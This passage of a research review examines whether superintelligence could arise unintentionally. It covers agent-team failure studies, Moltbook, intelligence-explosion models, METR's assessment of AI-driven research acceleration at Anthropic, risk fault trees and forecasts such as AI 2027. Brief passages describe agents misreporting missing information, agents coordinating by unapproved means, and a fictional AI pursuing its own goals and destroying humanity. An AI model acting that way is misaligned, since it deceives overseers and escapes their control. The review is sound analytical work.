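Averaged over all tasks and team types, working as a team lowered performance by 0.3%. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This supports those of Drexler's critics who expect integrated agents to win, since better models will pass that threshold on more tasks. But people will then attempt harder tasks, where a single agent again fails most of the time and a team may help.

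The experiment did not directly test the patchwork hypothesis. The teams were small, each ran on a single model, and the researchers designed how the members would communicate. A real network could contain far more agents with different skills, and its owners could spend more on a team than on a single agent.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 runs of seven popular systems for building agent teams, which failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. They identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. They attributed the failures more to how the teams were organised than to the models, so a better model would not necessarily fix the problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a later version of their dataset has 1,642 runs, and adds that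 interactions can cause failures even when every component works as designed. Checking the components therefore can't replace checking the whole system, both for failures and for unexpected abilities.

Each of these teams had a single owner. In a patchwork, the agents would work for different people and companies, with private information and sometimes opposing interests. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, using more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. Each agent had its own documents and passwords, could look up the other agents and their skills in a directory, and could reach them only by sending messages.

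The agents made little use of the directory. They contacted another agent mostly when the instructions said that agent had something they needed. In an antitrust case, one agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although an agent it had never contacted had the report. Adding new agents to a team often disrupted arrangements that had worked before. Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had replied, especially in larger teams.

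Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case where an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. They conclude that a system of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the protocol checks claims. The models were recent, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so the failure is not obviously due to weak models. Patchwork AGI requires agents to discover and combine skills without detailed instructions, and at present they do this badly. Better protocols or more training in teamwork might fix this, which could be the sudden improvement in orchestration that Tomašev and colleagues worry about.

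### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, was a much larger test. Agents post, comment and vote there, as people do on Reddit. Some posts that seemed to show agents becoming conscious made international news. But *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that a researcher traced several of the most popular screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed. Anyone with the right access key could post as an agent.

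Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, asked whether the more than two million agents on Moltbook were collectively intelligent. Their criterion was

g > max(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ)

where g is the quality of the group's result and each f is the quality of one member's result when it works alone. In other words, the group has to beat its best member.

The researchers posted 2,158 very difficult questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. Of these, 98.4% received no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer to only 0.14%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that powered agents on the site, answered 15.7% correctly alone. The discussions scored so low mostly because few questions drew comments, so the 35 that did are a fairer test of ability. The discussions got 8.6% of those right, while two leading models working alone got 14.3% and 20.0%.

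Li and colleagues then tried easier tasks. They posted 103 school mathematics problems and put the necessary facts in separate comments. Agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 attempts at the others were correct. In another task, an agent only had to continue a count by posting the next number. Of 50 such posts, 35 received no reply, and only 6 of the 17 comments on the rest followed the sequence. The agents could often combine information from others but rarely tried to.

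Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found the same lack of interaction in 1.3 million posts made over 40 days. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a further reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Most of this behaviour came from a file of instructions that each agent downloaded and followed every 30 minutes. Agents ignored general advice, such as upvoting good posts, until the site made it an explicit step in the file.

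Some studies are more favourable. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that about 185,000 active agents showed many of the statistical patterns of human communities, and *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents adopted and enforced their communities' norms. But *MoltNet* also found little real dialogue, and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes a well-connected network whose members mostly reacted in parallel instead of conversing. A network can have the statistical patterns of a society even if its members cannot solve a problem together.

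Moltbook is good evidence that connecting a huge number of capable agents is not enough. It is weaker evidence about agents with work to do, because its members had no shared task and gained nothing by helping each other. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes two cases from the same year in which agents with no approved way to coordinate found their own and developed roles and norms that nobody had assigned. Whether agents organise themselves may therefore depend more on their tasks than on their number.

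### Teams with a human director

People can also set up teams of agents for a particular purpose. Genewein and colleagues mention a system in which agents hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

Some work in mathematics should suit such a team unusually well. Suppose a researcher directs dozens of agents to rewrite a long proof in a language that lets a computer check every step. Different agents could work on the proof's many smaller results at the same time, and they would not have to trust each other's work because the computer would reject any faulty step. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied had no such checker for a claim about a contract or a missing document.

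Success would show what an organised collective can do. The researcher would have chosen the theorem and directed the team, so it would not show that a collective will organise itself. The achievement would also be limited to one field, which falls well short of superintelligence.

### Are agent networks like companies or markets?

Both Google DeepMind papers compare AI collectives to human institutions. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, but someone has to found it, hire the staff and decide what to study. A fully automated company would probably have founders too. It could overshoot by becoming more capable than they expected, but somebody would still have built it.

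A market is a better model of a system nobody designed. The price of wheat reflects what thousands of farmers, millers and shippers know, although none of them knows all of it. But a market mainly determines prices and who gets what. It won't lead anyone to prove a theorem unless someone pays for the proof. Human markets also rely on contracts, courts and accounts, which deter lying and allow mistakes to be corrected. Agent networks would need equivalents before they could handle complicated projects reliably.

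Companies already outperform individuals at many things, so a network of agents that merely matched a large company would not be superintelligent by the standard of Genewein and colleagues, which requires beating tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts in virtually every field. Greater speed and numbers might make this possible, but nobody has measured how the abilities of a mixed network grow as it adds agents.

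### When is a network one system?

The AI systems on the internet have a wide range of abilities between them, but they count as a single system only if they can combine those abilities on a new task. Suppose the manager of a town's water supply asks an AI assistant for a plan to remove salt from seawater. The assistant hires agents that specialise in chemistry, planning law and construction costs, and they hire others. Together they produce a better plan than any team of engineers could, then stop working together.

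This group can reasonably count as one system while the job lasts, because its members work towards one result and someone coordinates them. If the same network could do equally well on almost any request, it would be a superintelligence, even if its members changed each time. The manager would have intended only to get a plan, and each company only to sell its own agent.

Such a network could have superhuman breadth and performance without being a lasting agent. Its customers would set its goals, and each goal would end with the job, as with Drexler's services. To become a lasting agent, it would need a goal that persisted after jobs ended and members were replaced, and a way to direct its members towards that goal. Without such a goal, it would have no reason of its own to resist being shut down. But shutting it down could still be very difficult, because many companies would own its parts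 and a great many people would depend on them, as people do on the logics in Leinster's story.

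## Could automated AI research carry a system past what its developers intended?

A network of agents would need a great deal of organising before it could do everything, but a team of agents that did only AI research could still lead to superintelligence. An agent that writes training code or runs experiments is a limited tool, but its work produces a better AI model, which can then do the next round of research. This is the most likely way for a system to exceed what its developers intended, because they can approve each improvement and still misjudge the combined effect.

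### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described the process in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

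Good's argument started with a machine already better than people at everything. But the process requires only skill at AI research, because nothing else feeds back into the next machine. A company could start with a specialised research tool and have a general system after several rounds of improvement. Researchers now usually call this recursive self-improvement, where AI systems improve other AI systems, which then improve their successors.

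Good also assumed that each machine would add enough to keep the process going. There is an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too fast. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. No machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first, however many rounds follow.

Bostrom expressed this condition as a formula in *Superintelligence*:

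rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ resistance to improvement

Bostrom calls the effort put into improving a system "optimization power" and the system's resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". Effort depends on both the amount of work and the skill of whoever does it. At first, nearly all of it comes from people. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so every improvement also increases the effort. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence and resistance stays the same, the system improves exponentially. If resistance rises in step with effort, the system improves at a steady rate, and if resistance rises faster, improvement slows down.

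The formula summarizes well what people disagree about, but it can't produce a forecast by itself because none of its three quantities has an agreed unit.

### A model of the software loop

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, measure progress by the efficiency of AI software. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. They suppose that AI systems do all the research, from designing experiments to testing the results, and ask whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, also consider feedback loops in chip technology and chip production, though expanding production is slow because new factories take years to build.

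The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research (all the research done so far) doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling cumulative research makes software four times as efficient. If *r* is 0.5, cumulative research must quadruple to double efficiency.

More generally, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of efficiency. Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the AI researchers have become twice as efficient in the meantime, so the same chips do twice as much research per day. The time for each doubling, compared with the previous one, is

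2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200% | 1,023 years | No limit |
| 1 | 100% | 10 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 89% | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 71% | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

When *r* is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many would fit into a finite time. Real software would reach some limit first, so the last column is only a mathematical result. The column for ten doublings is more useful. Ten doublings would make software about a thousand times as efficient, and they would take about three years if *r* is 2 or about a thousand years if *r* is 0.5.

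Researchers estimate *r* by comparing past improvements in software with the growth of research effort. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho's *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) puts it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records. For AI software, Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a later version of the model. Each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the bottom of that range, and 61% as long at the top. The central estimate implies acceleration, but the range includes both an explosion and a rapid slowdown.

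The estimates are so uncertain partly because the number of researchers, computing power and software efficiency all increased over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. If much of the progress came from bigger experiments, extra research on a fixed stock of chips would achieve less than the historical figures suggest.

### Would one project pull far ahead?

The model treats AI research as a single activity, although many organisations do it. In 2008, Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one organisation could leave the others behind. Their exchange later appeared as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion of ability.

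Yudkowsky thought a single project might take an AI from below the human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and have much the same design, yet only humans have built rockets. A fairly small change in design can therefore make a huge difference to what a mind can do. He also thought history was a poor guide, because the brains that evolution improved had never improved the process of evolution itself.

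Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy. Companies buy each other's products, copy each other's ideas and hire each other's staff, so a project that relied only on its own discoveries would have to outdo everyone else combined. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory invented the computer mouse and deliberately built tools to help it build better tools. These tools changed computing but did not make the laboratory vastly more productive than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky answered that this loop of tools improving tools was too weak to count, because it left the researchers' brains unchanged.

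Later evidence supports Hanson's account of how AI improves. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Rival companies have also stayed close. GPT-5.5, for example, matched Claude Mythos Preview on many security tests. But a small lead can still become a large gap if progress accelerates. A company with a three-month lead is one doubling ahead if each doubling takes three months, but three doublings ahead if each takes one month.

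The answer matters more for who would control a superintelligence than for whether someone could build one unintentionally. If ideas spread quickly, several companies could overshoot at about the same time.

### Objections to runaway growth

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. One of his examples is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists has grown exponentially, but in his view progress has been roughly steady, because each advance is harder than the last.

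In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel uses its latest chips in the computers that design its next ones, yet its growth has slowed. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents suddenly started to improve software, hardware and energy would soon become the bottlenecks.

Both examples involved human researchers. Faster chips did not make Intel's engineers think faster or increase their number, whereas a fully automated laboratory would improve its researchers with every round. If one measures progress in doublings, steady progress from exponentially growing effort is also compatible with any value of *r*. Vinding's bottlenecks are a better reason to doubt that an explosion would continue for long, but a system could still go far beyond its developer's plans before a lack of hardware or energy stopped the explosion.

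In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that diminishing returns would probably stop the process early. He cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling chip density takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This is strong evidence that ideas get harder to find. But chip density doubled about 20 times over that period, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is only a little over four doublings, so *r* for chips was nearly 5. Chip-making is not AI software, so this figure can't be used in the model above, but it shows that returns can diminish severely and still be high enough for acceleration.

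A more serious difficulty is computing power. Automated researchers need it both to run and to test their ideas, so extra researchers on the same chips might spend much of their time waiting for experiments. If research output were proportional to the square root of labour and to the square root of computing power for experiments, a hundred times as much labour with the same computing power would produce only ten times as much output. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, the extra labour would achieve nothing.

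Experiments also take time, and training a large model from scratch takes months, however quickly its designers think. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A training run that needs half as much computation takes half as long on the same chips, or leaves room for a second run. This reply is convincing for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but less so for ideas whose benefits appear only in full-size models, since a company would still have to use most of its chips for one test.

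In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. Developers learn what works by using a technology in the real world, and safety concerns limit how quickly they can do so. A company has to introduce self-driving cars gradually because mistakes can kill people. AI research has fewer of these delays, since researchers can test a new training method on their own computers. But a model from an automated laboratory might still need long practical experience to become good at surgery or running a factory, which would leave it short of superintelligence for a while, even if it was already far better than people at mathematics and programming.

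### Progress before the loop closes

AI has improved quickly even without automated researchers. Genewein and colleagues measure growth in its resources by "effective compute", which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it. They estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on computing power 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

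An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress compounds each year. Genewein and colleagues mention evidence that algorithmic efficiency has recently improved about sixfold a year. If a company assumed threefold growth when the true rate was sixfold, it would underestimate effective compute by a factor of two after one year and eight after three.

More effective compute doesn't necessarily increase ability proportionately. Thorstad points out that exponential improvements in hardware have often produced only steady gains, for instance in chess ratings. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether abilities will grow steadily, exponentially or at some rate in between. They expect a recursive loop to slow down eventually, as other growth processes in nature do, but they say nobody knows when.

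### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first detailed outside study of whether this loop has started at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

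METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities.

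METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the current acceleration, and tentatively puts its share at about 80%. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers, so readers can check the benchmark trend but must largely trust METR about its cause.

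Faster progress doesn't always come from automated research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to begin around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. The same caution applies to AECI, since leading models that did well on benchmarks still fell short on Epoch AI's own research tasks.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute also contributes to progress, and its growth had not sped up, so software must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If software progress depends equally on labour and experiments, labour must have become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises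 the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain from their internal models.

Other measures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa, also at METR, used that figure to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working, but some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. If coding used to take half an engineer's time and the other half could not speed up, even instant coding would only double useful output. An eightfold rise suggests either that AI also sped up the rest of the work or that much of the new code is less valuable.

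METR's result doesn't show whether *r* is above 1, because people still do part of the research and the supply of chips is still growing. A new tool can also speed up research once, after which progress slows again as ideas become harder to find. Cotra points out that AI would have to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Several more years of data might show whether it does, but a developer that waited for that data could by then have built a more capable system than it intended.

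The acceleration came sooner than experts had expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the result surprised METR's own team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Part of the evidence came from unreleased models, so people outside the company could easily have missed it.

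### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage dangerous abilities, includes a threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years of progress in one year, compared with the pace without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

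On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. Neither statement means that Claude can already replace Anthropic's researchers.

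A developer's expectation of faster progress can give earlier warning than a benchmark trend, because the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time they show a speedup. But outsiders can't easily check such an expectation. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

Anthropic may have reached the threshold months earlier. In August, it had estimated the acceleration at below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still thought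 the models had probably not crossed it by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical importance, but it shows how hard it is to tell when a gradual process has passed a limit.

### What developers foresee and what they intend

Anthropic could hardly call recursive self-improvement an accident. *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, a trend that could lead to a system that designs its own successor without human help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further, reading "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan.

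The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) that Anthropic does not intend to let Claude design leading models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their successors.

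A developer can foresee a result without intending it. A drunk driver knows he might crash, and we call him reckless even though he doesn't want to. Anthropic has warned investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). If that happened, the company would not have intended the outcome, but it would have foreseen the risk and decided to take it.

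The details could still surprise everyone involved. A company might ask its research agents to cut the cost of training by a fifth, and they might find a way to cut it by 90%. If the company has already scheduled its next training run and keeps the original budget, the run will have ten times the effective compute that the planners expected, or about a year's extra progress at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate. People approved both the research and the run, intending to train a better model, but nobody chose to build one that capable.

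A single surprise of this size would probably not produce a superintelligence. Several in a row might, if the company put each new model to work on the next one before testing it properly. The company would then be relying on agents whose abilities it had not measured to make changes its staff might not understand. Anthropic warns of a similar danger in its filing, saying it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its work.

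A smaller developer might not foresee any of this. Suppose a start-up sells a program that finds faster ways to run calculations on graphics chips. The start-up intends to save its customers money, and the program may have no other abilities. If a leading AI laboratory uses the program to train its models, the start-up has helped to automate AI research, perhaps without thinking of its product that way. But the laboratory would know what it was using the program for.

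Even a laboratory that watches closely may notice an acceleration late. In its filing of 2 November, Anthropic said it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it had happened. METR needed eleven weeks of privileged access to estimate an acceleration that had begun about a year earlier. If *r* is well above 1, later doublings could take less than eleven weeks.

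## How do forecasters model the arrival of superintelligence, and where does intention enter?

If an AI company can be late to notice a speed-up in its own research, people outside it need forecasts even more. Forecasters have used diagrams of the conditions for a disaster, estimates of computing power, detailed stories, surveys of experts and maps of possible routes to superintelligence. Most of this work concerns when a superintelligence could arrive or what harm it might do. Forecasters usually assume an answer to whether anyone would have intended to build it, rather than deriving one.

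### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how a system such as a nuclear power station could fail. They put the failure at the top of a diagram, the events or conditions that could cause it underneath, and their causes below that. The branches meet at logic gates. At an AND gate, the event above happens only if everything directly below it happens. At an OR gate, any one of the causes is enough.

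Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for a superintelligence that seizes control and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Superintelligence must be possible through recursive self-improvement, someone must create a "seed AI" that can begin the process, and attempts to contain it must fail. People must also fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals by itself, and nobody must be able to deter it.

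The seed AI could take any one of several forms, so the model joins them with an OR gate. It could be a general AI, a partial imitation of the human brain, a complete emulation of a human brain, or a specialist in self-improvement that is very good at programming and AI research but below the human level at most other things.

Barrett and Baum say the seed AI requires a human project to build it, since it will presumably not "spontaneously materialize out of thin air". Yet one branch of their tree is a general AI that arises from a network of AIs, and they suggest that a review board might have less influence over this than over a large, dedicated project. The tree can therefore represent collective emergence, although that fits awkwardly with the need for a human project. It can also represent overshoot, because an AI that specializes in self-improvement might advance too quickly for anyone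 to intervene.

Barrett and Baum's tree has no branch for accidental emergence, because it covers what developers build but not what they believe they are building. Those beliefs would affect containment, since developers who mistook a superintelligence for an ordinary specialised tool would leave it uncontained. This case is not among Barrett and Baum's examples, which suggest that developers might leave a superintelligence uncontained because they cannot contain it, expect containment to fail, or want it to take control.

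They gave no probabilities, so the following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose a company automates its AI research (0.3), the next model is far more capable than planned (0.2), and the company's tests miss this (0.1). If the three steps are independent, an AND gate multiplies them, which gives 0.006. Now suppose an OR gate joins this route to two other independent routes, with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The chance that at least one of the three happens is

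1 − (0.994 × 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.075

Independence is a strong assumption, because a fierce race between companies could make all three steps more likely at once. The table shows how much the assumption matters when the probability of each step stays the same.

| Assumption | Three-step route | At least one route |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is independent | 0.006 | 0.075 |
| The three steps coincide as often as possible, but the routes are independent | 0.1 | 0.16 |
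| The three steps are independent, but the routes coincide as often as possible | 0.006 | 0.05 |

If the steps in a chain tend to happen together, the whole chain is more likely than it would be if they were independent, but correlation between alternative routes lowers the chance that at least one of them happens. A forecaster who gets every individual probability right but ignores these correlations can still produce a result several times too high or too low.

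The choice of gate can matter even more. Barrett and Baum did not know whether developers would need safety measures both before and during self-improvement, or whether either would be enough, so they marked the gate "AND/OR?". If each type of measure had a 0.3 chance of failing (a made-up figure), independently of the other, the chance of overall failure would be 0.09 with an AND gate, where both must fail, and 0.51 with an OR gate, where one failure is enough.

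A decade later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, concludes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are difficult to use directly for setting risk thresholds or prioritizing safety measures.

### One chain or many routes?

Sotala (2016) argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that AI risk could arise by many routes, any one of which could be sufficient, so blocking one of them is not enough. The argument is a reply to critics, who sometimes dismiss arguments about AI risk for depending on a long chain of events that must all happen. The routes can also combine. Sotala gives the example of an AI that gradually gains a great deal of power and then finds a way to make itself far more powerful.

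*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains how the two kinds of model limit the probability of a disaster. In a conjunctive model, the disaster requires several conditions, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several causes is enough, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely cause. The paper gives Carlsmith's model of the risk from power-seeking AI as an example of a conjunctive model.

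Sotala is right that refuting one story does not refute the rest. But a long list of routes isn't by itself evidence of a high probability, since each route may be a chain of unlikely steps. If a hundred independent routes each have a 0.01% probability, the chance that at least one of them occurs is only about 1%.

A forecaster who lists separate routes can include all four senses of "unintended" by adding a route for each. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) covers both individual AIs and collectives, and discusses dangerous abilities that could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. A forecaster who counts only disasters that occur after superintelligence arrives will therefore miss some of the routes.

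### How much computing power did evolution use?

Some forecasters have used natural selection to estimate how much computing power a search for general intelligence would need. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate the computation needed, using the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, one that could drastically change the world economy. She compared six estimates based on biology, including the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. The largest was the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past.

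Her calculation has two parts:

1. Animals with neurons have existed for roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. At any moment, about 10^21 of them were alive. Most were tiny, so she assumed that each performed about as much computation as a nematode worm, or 10^4 arithmetic operations per second. Together they performed 10^25 per second.

Multiplying 10^16 by 10^25 gives 10^41 operations. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its *StarCraft* program, with about 10^23 operations, less than a second's worth of evolution by this measure.

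Cotra treated 10^41 as a rough upper limit on the computation needed. She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much or less would be enough, and only a 10% chance that evolution was the best guide to the amount. Engineers have advantages over evolution, such as cleaner tests of the behaviour they want and populations no larger than necessary.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) had made an earlier estimate based on the number of neurons instead of the number of worms. They estimated that computers would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. That is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations over the year, a range that includes Cotra's figure. A more efficient search than evolution might need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude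 fewer operations, but they had no good way to tell which.

They also examined the problem that people can only ask about evolution on a planet where intelligence evolved. Intelligence might appear on most planets with life or on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, every civilisation that asked would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

This weakens Cotra's upper limit. Her figure covers the computation on a planet where the search succeeded. If the search succeeds on only one planet in a million, someone repeating it would need about a million attempts on average, or 10^47 operations.

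The severity of the problem depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under the "self-indication assumption", people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed. This favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be more observers. Under the main alternative, the "self-sampling assumption", people should reason as if they were picked only from the observers who actually exist, and they need other evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom examine how long the main steps in evolution took and which abilities evolved more than once. They conclude that this evidence rules out many, but not all, of the specific ways intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve.

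Estimates like these concern what a given amount of computation could produce, regardless of what the person running it intends. They are useful for studying overshoot because they suggest when an ambitious training run might succeed sooner than planned. They can't be used to distinguish between spontaneous emergence, accidental emergence and deliberate success. Cotra's forecast also assumed that researchers would be trying to build a transformative model.

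### How the compute forecast turned out

Cotra combined her estimates with forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress to get a median date in the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this is about twenty years too late, although many of her more controversial assumptions held up.

Cotra's main mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to more than 200 times as much effective compute. A developer who had planned around the forecast could have overshot badly without any sudden breakthrough.

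Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Tom Davidson's 2023 version added recursive self-improvement and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. With the observed growth rates, Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030.

### AI 2027 and Sable

A written scenario can show how people might make decisions as well as how fast technology might advance. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research, and each model helps to build the next. Eventually, staff find evidence that one of the models is pursuing goals of its own. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the company slows down and builds a system that people can understand better. *Eli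 Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP interview with one of the scenario's authors, discusses both endings.

OpenBrain intends to automate research and build superintelligence, but it does not intend the goals the AI ends up with. Progress also goes somewhat beyond what the company intended, because the research soon moves too fast for the staff to follow.

The authors have revised their forecasts several times. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) tracks their median dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The dates moved later during 2025, then two authors moved theirs earlier at the start of 2026. By then, the group was also forecasting an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines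 Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at 70 to 90% of the pace in the story. At 75% of that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The story's prediction that coding automation would be the main development of early 2026 held up well, but its account of a centralised Chinese AI effort in mid-2026 did not.

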